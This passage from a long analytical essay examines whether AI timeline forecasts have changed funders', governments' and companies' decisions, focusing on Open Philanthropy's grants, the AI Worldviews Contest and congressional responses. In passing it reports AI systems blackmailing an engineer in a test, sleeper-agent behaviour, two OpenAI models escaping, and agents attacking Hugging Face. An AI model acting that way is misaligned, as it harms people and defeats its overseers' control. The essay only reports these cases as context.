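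Cook replied that the main results leave out spending after the alarm and so avoid this error. The reviewer thought the model was broadly on the right track but had mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. They also questioned the assumption that there is a single funder. A foundation that controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond, since its early spending may lead them to save. The problem then becomes a game, which is much harder to solve. Cook thought one big funder was a reasonable approximation because AI safety funders share a goal.

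The 2022 model's inputs are also out of date. Cook's short timeline gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025. The model assumed $4 billion in capital, while *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets, only part of which would go to AI safety. The difference matters because the model's best spending rate rises with the amount of capital. The qualitative results, that shorter timelines favour faster spending and that small changes in belief matter little, are more believable than any of the percentages.

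### The argument that timelines seldom matter

A spending schedule is the decision that most obviously depends on when AGI arrives. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that most other choices do not. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away instead of a hundred, but thought the correct actions were mostly the same within a more reasonable range. Surveys and reports had already established that AGI this century was plausible, and he expected much less benefit from making the date more precise.

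He drew partly on his own experience. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, and they were right. Being right didn't help them prepare much, because they still had to examine each system's risks when it arrived and coordinate with other organisations. He said he would reconsider if someone could point to several historical cases in which timeline work had led people to make sensible changes to their plans that the older evidence couldn't have justified.

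*AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, a post by johnswentworth (2022), makes a similar argument with numbers. It estimates that, at any given time, putting the best available safety idea into practice would take about 18 months. It argues that if AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. Training new researchers takes longer to produce results, so the cutoff for that is about five years.

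These thresholds are useful, but AI forecasts now fall within them. In 2022, few forecasters expected AGI within 18 months. The AI Futures Project now puts the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, about 13 months away, at 35–65%. For anyone who takes that forecast seriously, johnswentworth's argument implies that timelines now matter a great deal for both research and training.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development consider timelines a distraction. One argued that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing, and that a pause makes sense on almost any timeline. The same campaigner described people who gave up projects that would peak in 2029, then spent months looking for something faster and found something worse. If that is common, timeline forecasts lead the people who react to them most to make worse decisions.

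The people who replied to Brundage had other decisions in mind. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022) accepts many of his points but argues that the best policy strategy changes when timelines differ by more than a couple of years. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed to very expensive projects, such as funding a leading AI lab or buying chips, which could use nearly all of the effective altruism movement's money. If such a project helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the amount worth paying for the project. Brundage agreed that this was a prominent counterexample, though he thought such projects were less sensitive to timelines than they first appeared.

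Researchers who commented on johnswentworth's post made a different point, that safety techniques built for today's AI systems may fail on a different design, and AGI is more likely to resemble today's systems if it comes soon. The reply was that people should then forecast the design directly. For a funder choosing between research projects, that forecast would be worth more than a date, which is only an indirect clue to which techniques will still work.

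### Where the work would make the most difference

Even with a perfectly accurate timeline, a funder has to multiply the probability that AGI arrives in 2027 by how much good the funder could do if it did. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this potential good "leverage". It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045.

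Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future it saves. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good that future would be, accounting for dangers such as coups, war and the hasty adoption of bad values. Their absolute estimates differed by a factor of three to five, but both rated the future higher if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. This counts against the common assumption that leverage is highest if AI comes soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem and the risk of takeover is greater.

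Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately may well meet that condition, and should focus on early arrival. Funders probably can't meet it, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, so it thinks they should plan for arrival closer to 2035. Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045 for work on making the future better if there is no takeover. It presents all this as rough, and the two researchers wrote that they could have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had made their estimates on a different day.

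*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, also proposes forecasting when the most important decisions about AI will happen instead of when AGI will arrive. This is closer to what a planner needs, since some of those decisions will come years before or after any technical milestone. The post starts from the rough timeline views of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then multiplies each period's probability by a guess at leverage and rescales the results to 100%.

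| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective from then until 2036. Without the leverage adjustment, starting work now covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance. Taking the degree gives up the first 15 points but multiplies the other 45 by 1.4, which makes 63, so the degree is worth slightly more. With the adjustment, starting work now is worth 87 points and the degree about 60.

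Both calculations use the same forecast of when decisions will happen and differ only in their leverage figures. Skipping the degree becomes the better choice once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is from 2029 to 2036. The post's figure of 3 is well above that, but it comes from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and according to the post, its multipliers may be totally wrong. A funder who knew the exact probability of AGI in each year could still make the wrong choice because of an error in the leverage estimate, and hardly anyone has tried to measure leverage.

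### Which decisions a timeline can change

Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that planners should stop trying to choose between short and long timelines. Experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and individual forecasters are often very uncertain. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Anyone who plans only for the median won't hedge against an early arrival or start slow projects that would be useful if transformative AI arrives late. Ord thinks the world at large does too little hedging and AI safety specialists may be doing too little work on slow projects.

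One of Ord's examples is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If a quick project would be finished in time either way, the slow one is better when

value of slow project × probability that it pays off in time > value of quick project

At 80%, the book has to be 1.25 times as valuable as the quick alternative. Ord considers differences larger than that common, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. But a reader who accepts the AI Futures Project's range for AI that beats top experts before 2028 would give the book at most a 35–65% chance of paying off in time. At 35% it has to be nearly three times as valuable. (These sums leave out leverage, which Ord also expects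 to favour early work.)

The same comparison separates the decisions that depend on timelines from those that don't:

| Decision | How a timeline affects it |
|---|---|
| Better risk assessment for AI systems, basic safety research, getting capable people into government | Very little, because the work is useful on any timeline |
| Yearly spending rate | A lot if the median moves by a decade, hardly at all if a probability moves by a few points |
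| Outreach to school students, support for candidates in junior political offices, building a safety field in China | Strongly, because the benefits take many years to arrive |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques, investment in today's leading AI companies | Strongly, because the techniques may become outdated and other companies may take the lead |
| Projects that would use up most of a funder's capital | Roughly in proportion to the probability that AI arrives while the project can still help |

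The first row follows Brundage, and the examples of slow and fast strategies come from Forethought. A funder whose grants mostly belong in the first row has little reason to pay for a better timeline. A funder deciding whether to back a ten-year programme could gain a lot from a forecast if the funder's current estimate is close enough to the switching point that a plausible forecast would change the decision.

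## Did Open Philanthropy's AI models change its grants?

An AI forecasting model had its best chance of changing a funder's choices at Open Philanthropy, because Cotra and Carlsmith both worked there and their colleagues made grants in the field their reports describe. It is also the best-documented case so far, because people who worked at or near the foundation have argued in public about how much the reports mattered.

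### What the models were for

AI was a priority at Open Philanthropy before either report existed. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%. He wrote that AI would probably be a focus area even if he didn't believe this, but that the belief was an important reason for giving it such a high priority.

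This is an unusually good record of a default choice. It is dated, it came four years before Cotra's draft, and it contains something close to a switching point. But it gives no budget for either case, so an outsider can't work out how much money depended on the 10%.

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) explains that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given its leaders and programme officers major weight in choosing strategies, causes and grants. A model could therefore change the grants only by changing the minds of people like Karnofsky. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, he called Cotra's framework "the main factor in my specific forecasts", so the model shaped the beliefs of the person overseeing the AI grants. But the probability he had tied to AI's priority hardly moved. The 2021 figures below are from Cold Takes, and the last row is from a comment he wrote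 in December 2025.

| Karnofsky's forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, before Bio Anchors | More than 10% | – | – |
| 2021, after Bio Anchors | More than 10% | About 50% | About 67% |
| December 2025 | More than 50% | – | – |

"More than 10%" is only a lower bound, so Karnofsky's estimate could have changed somewhat between 2016 and 2021. But it was already above his own threshold before Cotra began work on her model, and it was still above it afterward.

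Bio Anchors could still have been worth commissioning if there was a real chance beforehand that it would take Karnofsky below that threshold. He didn't need an exact date from it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) defended the method as useful while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. If he wanted only a rough range, the widely quoted median was the part of the output he relied on least.

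Cotra was also working on how fast the foundation should spend. In 2021 she described a project to estimate the value of the "last longtermist dollar", which is the good done per dollar by the least valuable grant the foundation expected to make to benefit the long-run future. A grant that does more good per dollar than that is worth making now, and one that does less should wait. Shorter timelines would normally lower this bar, because the foundation would have fewer years to find something better. This is probably the most direct way a timeline model could affect grants, but we would need a record of the bar before and after each forecast to show that the foundation used it.

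### The dispute of December 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought money from Open Philanthropy, and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he accused the foundation of basing its funding decisions on bad forecasts. He took Cotra's 30-year median and Carlsmith's 5% risk as typical of its views before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He recalled its staff telling him in person that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

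Yudkowsky invited insiders to prove him wrong by showing that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He said he wouldn't count evidence that it had tolerated dissent.

This standard is sensible, and some of the replies don't meet it. Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017, in which staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median dates for AGI ranging from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Both replies are evidence that short timelines were common in the foundation's circle, but neither connects them to a grant.

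The replies about money came on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, agreed that a 30-year median timeline and a 10% risk of ruin was a fair summary of the foundation's view in about 2020. He doubted that this view much affected its technical research grants. He wrote that people almost always want to act on shorter timelines and higher risks than they consider most likely, because they can influence those cases most.

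Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, went further. His sense was that most of the foundation's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement, which tied the priority of the whole cause to AI arriving within twenty years. He also noted that a scenario can strongly influence grants even if everyone making them thinks it is unlikely.

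Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, conceded that his old timelines might count as bad, since he now puts the chance at more than 50% by about 2031. But he wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed ample to justify urgent action. He had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten years, five years or three. He compared himself to a trader who cares a lot about whether to buy a stock and much less about the full probability distribution of its future price.

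Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and compared the foundation to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within the week. In his view, a funder that says AI is probably far off but pays for some papers just in case will attract researchers who tell it what it wants to hear. Shah's experience suggests that the foundation at least worried about this. When he worked at a Berkeley research centre that it funded, a member of the foundation's staff refused to tell him their view on a question, so that grantees wouldn't tailor their work to that view.

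All of these accounts are from memory, and none comes from a neutral source. Karnofsky was defending his own record. Shah's view of the risk was close to the one under attack. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from 2019, he guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction even without further work by longtermists. Yudkowsky described himself as an outsider who hadn't engaged much with the foundation. One commenter tried to support Yudkowsky with a document, recalling that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. But that grant dates from 2016, so neither Cotra's model nor Carlsmith's can explain it.

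### What the accounts imply about the models

If Yudkowsky is right, the models strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's grants and probably made them worse, by leading the foundation to spend too little on urgent work. The headline median made little difference if the replies are right that the foundation would have made much the same grants with a different one.

A simple calculation shows how the replies could be right. Suppose one grant helps only if transformative AI arrives within thirty years and another helps only if it arrives later. Let p be the chance of the earlier arrival, and let k be how many times as much good the first grant does when it helps. The first grant is better when

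p·k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

With a 30-year median, p is 50%, so the first grant is better if k is above 1. The Coefficient Giving post on decision timelines gives 3 as a guess for this multiplier in the years before 2029. If k is 3, the first grant is better whenever p is above 25%, so a model that moved p from 50% to 30%, or to 90%, would not change the choice.

The argument is weaker for very early dates. If the chance of AI by 2036 is 10%, a grant that helps only by then has to do nine times as much good as one that helps only afterwards. The first few grants for a neglected scenario may well do that much good, but later ones will do less, so the number worth making depends on that probability. A shorter median could therefore have moved a lot of money towards urgent projects, even at a foundation that already funded some. Shah and Shlegeris give good reasons to think that the median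 didn't determine whether Open Philanthropy prepared for early AI, but they leave open whether it affected how much the foundation spent on preparing.

Open Philanthropy could easily have seen what a much shorter forecast looked like. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that he had changed each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose their settings to fit their intuitions, while Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, Open Philanthropy could have asked in 2020 which grants it would make if Kokotajlo's settings were correct. Karnofsky's question about what to do with ten years left is nearly the same. A list of the grants that came out of it would be the best evidence for his side, but his reply doesn't name any.

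The foundation's staff corrected the timeline before ChatGPT appeared. Cotra shortened her median timeline by ten years in the summer of 2022. Davidson's takeoff model came out only in early 2023, but someone who had worked on it wrote that the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. If the median timeline determined funding, grants made in 2022 should have shifted towards people who expected AI soon.

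Nobody in the dispute made that comparison, and 2022 would be a difficult year to study because any change in the grants around then has several possible causes. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, hired some of the people who had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants. The exchange then collapsed in November, the same month ChatGPT came out.

Karnofsky also defended the results. He recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and less effort on policy, and that some thought the foundation should fund anything that could plausibly absorb money. He believes that following this advice would often have been worse than what the foundation did, even if AGI is now a year away. He may be right, but he is judging his own decisions and gives no estimate of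 what the alternative grants would have achieved.

### How the technical grants were made

Cotra's account of the same period makes both the median and the short-timeline scenarios look less important. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization for people who want to do good, she said that most of Open Philanthropy's decisions about technical AI safety research grants between 2015 and 2022 were based on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety."

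Cotra joined in 2016 and made no grants for six years. She started because FTX collapsed, leaving hundreds of people without grants they had been promised. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. Another funder's bankruptcy caused this well-documented change in what the foundation funded.

Cotra's account is hard to reconcile with part of what Shlegeris wrote. A funder aiming a grant at a short-timeline scenario needs some idea of how the research would help if AI came soon. Cotra said that the foundation never really had a developed strategy for how a line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and that this had put her off joining the grantmaking. Perhaps timelines affected the size of the AI budget and the choice of fields, while grantmakers chose recipients based on their judgments of people. Her description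 covers only technical research, so policy grants may have worked differently.

There was a reasonable argument for the rules of thumb. Forming a detailed view of each research direction takes months, and little money goes out in the meantime. The funder will probably still be uncertain afterwards and still want to fund a range of directions, so it might as well do that now and rely on advisers.

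Cotra sympathized with this view but disagreed. In her experience, doing the homework changes the details of decisions in ways that can matter a lot. A grantmaker who understands a field can go to a researcher, work out the most useful version of their idea and propose funding that. The usual calculation of decision value misses this benefit because it compares a fixed list of options, and the homework adds a new one. Cotra admitted she might not be great at defending the approach, and she didn't compare grants made with and without it.

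She wanted to be able to defend grants as well as she could defend her own research. After months of work on a question such as AI timelines, she could usually answer intelligent critics, whether they thought her too worried or not worried enough. So Bio Anchors may have affected Open Philanthropy's grants less through its median than through the habits its builder brought to grantmaking.

### The request for agent benchmarks

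Cotra took over the technical safety portfolio in late 2023. She mostly kept to the rules of thumb for renewals and for applicants the foundation already knew. She put her detailed work into a request for proposals, published that November, for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems) that test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions). Cotra called it by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical request the foundation had issued. It led to $25 million in grants, and a broader companion request on AI's effects in the world led to another $2–3 million.

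This request is the clearest candidate for a decision changed by a forecast. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says the institute was told that results from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired the request. In the tournament, subject experts and experienced forecasters debated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. According to the chief executive, participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and the tournament showed that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's impact.

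The funder's request, which is still on Coefficient Giving's website, supports part of this. In it, the foundation argued that existing benchmarks were too easy or too far removed from real work. An AI system might score perfectly at finding simple facts on the web, and no one could tell from that how close it was to doing more consequential tasks. People with different intuitions could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same results, and debate seldom led them to agree. A footnote gives the tournament as an example of such a debate.

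So the funder used the tournament as evidence that experts disagree, and the footnote doesn't rely on any probability the participants gave. The tournament's forecasts also came from human judgment, not a quantitative model. If this is the best example of a forecast changing Open Philanthropy's grants, it supports studying forecasters' disagreements more than building timeline models.

It is also unclear how much the tournament mattered. The argument for harder benchmarks would still be good without the footnote, because the existing ones were clearly limited. But if experts in the tournament had converged after discussing benchmark results, the case for new tests would have been weaker. Nobody has published a plan from before the tournament, so outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have gone ahead without it. Cotra's move into grantmaking and her wish for better evidence about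 agents might have been reason enough.

Later corrections to the tournament's forecasts don't help much with this question. Many participants underestimated AI progress, but faster progress makes easy benchmarks useless sooner, which strengthens the case for the request.

Cotra described an alternative only afterwards. She said a sceptic of her high-effort approach could argue that she might have funded twice as much by picking the easiest opportunities in ten different areas. Taken literally, that means the choice was between $25 million for benchmarks and $50 million for other grants. The benchmark grants had to do twice as much good per dollar as the alternatives if the unspent $25 million was worthless, but only more good per dollar if the foundation could later spend that money just as well. Cotra is pretty happy with how the request turned out, but said her wider attempt at this style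 of grantmaking was not a wild success.

Benchmarks can also be harmful if they help companies build more capable agents. One critic noted that at least two of the grants went to professors who develop agents, including about $1 million to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark. Open Philanthropy had anticipated this objection. *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, a summary from the time, mentions a post by Cotra on whether the requests for proposals would speed up AI capabilities.

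Coefficient Giving evidently thought the gap remained. In a later request, titled *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, it returned to agent benchmarks, this time for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe.

Forecasts influenced the companion request more directly, because Coefficient Giving used it to offer funding for them. The funder named the tournament as a model for the expert forecasts it wanted, and was especially interested in conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has since done commissioned research to inform the funder's grants, but hasn't said which grants changed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting carries a February 2026 notice that the funder is winding down its Forecasting Fund. It may have found forecasts less useful than it had hoped, or it may have better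 uses for the money.

Open Philanthropy could have kept the records needed to settle such questions. Prieto (2022) described how its staff often wrote down predictions when investigating a grant, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would reach a milestone within a year, and later checked them. To test a forecast's effect on a grant, they would only have had to also record what they would have funded without it.

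### The AI Worldviews Contest

According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), the organization held a contest to find new considerations that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk, and awarded $225,000 to six entries in August 2023. Yudkowsky cited the contest as evidence of bias, because all the money went to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk.

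He was right about the direction. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable and escape control. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their trainers. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably would not cause extinction. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of catastrophe from historical comparisons. Alex Bates found that allowing for uncertainty in a model like Carlsmith's makes a low-risk world more likely than the usual estimates suggest.

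When readers complained, an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the judges had wanted the best challenges to the foundation's worldview, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation was. This is only a partial explanation, because an essay could also have challenged the foundation's staff by arguing that the risk was higher, at 80% for example. In a 2021 survey, four of them put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%.

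The winners alone can't show that the judges were biased, though. We would also need to know what the losing entries argued. If half of the good entries argued for more worry and half for less, unbiased judges would have a 1 in 64 chance of picking six sceptical winners. If four-fifths were sceptical, the chance would be about 1 in 4.

The employee also said that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton", and that the foundation had no single view. A commenter in the 2025 dispute had the impression that Open Philanthropy wasn't excited about the entries and had run the contest only because FTX started one and then collapsed. Open Philanthropy reported no change to a forecast or a budget when it announced the awards. If the prize money shifted the foundation's views towards longer timelines, as Yudkowsky's account would suggest, the effect was too small for the judges to mention.

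## What have AI forecasts changed in governments, AI companies and careers?

Forecasters and their readers credit AI forecasts with shaping White House policy, AI companies' safety rules and many people's careers. Most of these claims have less evidence behind them than the claims about Open Philanthropy, whose staff at least argued in public about how they made grants. The table grades five of these claims by the public evidence for them. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, in the third row, runs forecasting projects and workshops for governments and companies.

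| Claim | Decision named | Default choice known | Who vouches for the influence | Result judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* shaped US policy on AI | No | No | Commentators | No |
| The Forecasting Research Institute informed AI companies' rules on dangerous capabilities | No | No | The institute | No |
| The Swift Centre is informing a UK minister's policy | No | No | The centre | No |
| A staff survey led Anthropic to rate one risk as very low | Yes | No | Anthropic, according to METR | No |
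| Shorter timelines turned 80,000 Hours towards AGI | Yes | Partly | 80,000 Hours | No |

Only the decision-makers in the last two rows, Anthropic and 80,000 Hours, confirmed the influence. Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions and 80,000 Hours on a broad analysis of AI trends, so neither credited a particular forecasting model.

### *AI 2027* in Washington

US Vice President JD Vance has mentioned *AI 2027* in public, and he read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, in a 2026 video. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science", claimed a much larger effect. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argued that the United States had built its entire national AI policy on the idea that AGI was imminent. He reported that when Kokotajlo moved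 his forecast to a later date, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

Krishnan's anger suggests that at least one official had taken the date seriously. But Marcus doesn't name a policy that the White House reopened after the correction, and it is hard to say which one it should have reopened, because someone who expects AGI in 2027 could want to slow AI development, for fear of losing control of AGI, or speed it up, for fear that China will build AGI first. One critic argued that the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. A reader replied that it was a great success for any piece of writing if the Vice President mentioned a pause as even conceivable. Both could be right, since an official can consider an idea without changing a decision.

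The forecasters have since sharply shortened their timelines again, so an official who became less worried when Marcus said the scenario had been postponed would now have to reconsider.

If *AI 2027* influenced officials, the story probably mattered more than the timeline model behind it. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings" about the date. Many readers had evidently remembered the year in the title. An official who planned around 2027 would have used an earlier date than the forecasters' own median estimates.

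### Incidents and warnings in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly explained their concern about AI by citing what AI systems have done. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents", AI systems that could behave normally for months before activating. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an account of the hearing, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi also used fiction, playing a clip from *The Matrix* and telling his colleagues that its rogue AI army is a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025).

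That September, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. If testing suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would have to propose options for government oversight, possibly including nationalisation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This comes close to writing a switching point into law, but the bill doesn't attach a number to "likely". Two officials could agree that the test results implied a 30% chance of superintelligence and still disagree about whether the department had to act. Someone would also have to estimate that probability from the test results, and a forecasting model could help.

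By June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) could describe a "familiar pattern" in which an AI company releases a frighteningly powerful model and officials scramble to respond. The next few months fitted it fairly well:

- In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order companies to take emergency action against dangerous AI systems. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed an escape by two of its models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Lieu's website.
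- On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.
- A week later, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. The researcher had warned that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

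The researcher's warning was a forecast with a date, but lawmakers had no model to examine. They presumably took it seriously because it came from someone inside the company. Timeline models may have helped form such insiders' beliefs years earlier, but that influence would be almost impossible to trace from the bills.

An event just before a bill may also have affected only the bill's timing. The bill that Gold described, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was probably already being prepared when the researcher resigned. Sanders can't have timed his announcement to respond to a model that OpenAI released the same day, unless he knew about the release in advance.

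Forecasters spoke to members of Congress that month, but after these bills had appeared. Sanders invited Ajeya Cotra, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, to brief senators privately on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee that Hawley chairs on 30 September, a year and a day after Hawley introduced his bill.

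In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, a five-minute talk, Kokotajlo (2026) gave one timeline estimate, a personal guess of about 50% that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. He relied much more on the Hugging Face incident, in which about a thousand AI agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models. He recommended better transparency into AI companies, which would be worthwhile even if the probability were far below 50%, because the burden is small compared with the danger. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to perhaps 10%. That would be a large sacrifice for the companies, so the probability matters more to a senator deciding whether to require it.

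Kokotajlo told the senators that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't meaningfully done so. He argued that if they did, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow.

Forecasts may have more influence on preparation than on regulation. Wagstaff (2026), in a presentation on AI legislation, lists an AI Futures Steering Committee among the measures in the 2026 defence act and labels its purpose risk mitigation. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, claims that a small team of analysts could have predicted AI's rising demand for energy years in advance, but that federal agencies had neither the staff nor the mandate. This is plausible, though in hindsight it is easy to choose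 a trend that continued. The same team would also have made some wrong predictions, and the government might have spent money acting on them.

### What reaches a British minister

The director of the Swift Centre, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as JamesN, previously led the UK Treasury's economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. In April 2026 he said that if an adviser puts a raw percentage in a written submission to a minister, someone in the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back for being too technical before the minister sees it. If the number does get through, he said, the minister probably won't know what to do with it. He had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

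He also thinks forecasters often answer questions nobody in government asked. Senior officials have told him they don't know which risks to examine, and a more accurate probability for some other event doesn't help them.

In his view, the main benefit of forecasting comes when two colleagues who both call something "likely" have to give numbers and find that they are 40 percentage points apart. Exposing a disagreement is most useful when the two estimates fall on either side of the point where the best decision changes. The funder with two options, for example, should spend fast if the chance of short timelines is above one-third. If one adviser estimates 30% and another 70%, they should recommend different actions, and vague words could hide this from everyone in the meeting. If they estimate 45% and 85%, the gap is just as wide, but both should recommend spending fast.

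The director would count the process as a victory if it involved structured reasoning and exposed hidden risks, even if the final advice stayed the same. When the advice doesn't change, the process hasn't improved that decision. It could still be worthwhile if it changes the advice often enough, but someone would have to count how often that happens.

An employee of Founders Pledge, which also funds forecasting, heard similar opinions while investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the employee interviewed saw good forecasts as something like a side effect of asking useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. The employee also knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. This supports the director's account of what people value, but neither the director nor the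 employee compared decisions made with and without the process.

The Founders Pledge employee was responding to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold. The essay estimates that effective altruists have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and argues that this has led to hardly any demonstrably better decisions. The Swift Centre's director replied that the centre's work had informed decisions at leading AI companies and that it was advising a UK minister's team on a central part of the team's policy. He didn't name the policy, and he has a financial interest in the question because the centre earns most of its income from such projects.

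He has tried to make forecasts easier for officials to use. In *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*, he described a competition in which the centre supplied forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template for policy advice. The advice was meant for an official with 15 minutes to read it and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The competition could show whether people can write usable advice from forecasts. To learn whether the forecasts improve decisions, the centre would need to give some officials advice that includes the forecasts and others the same advice without them.

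### What AI companies act on

In reply to the same essay, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said the institute had informed decisions on leading AI companies' capability scaling policies, which require stronger safeguards as AI systems become more dangerous. He couldn't publish many of the details, and he named no company, safeguard or threshold.

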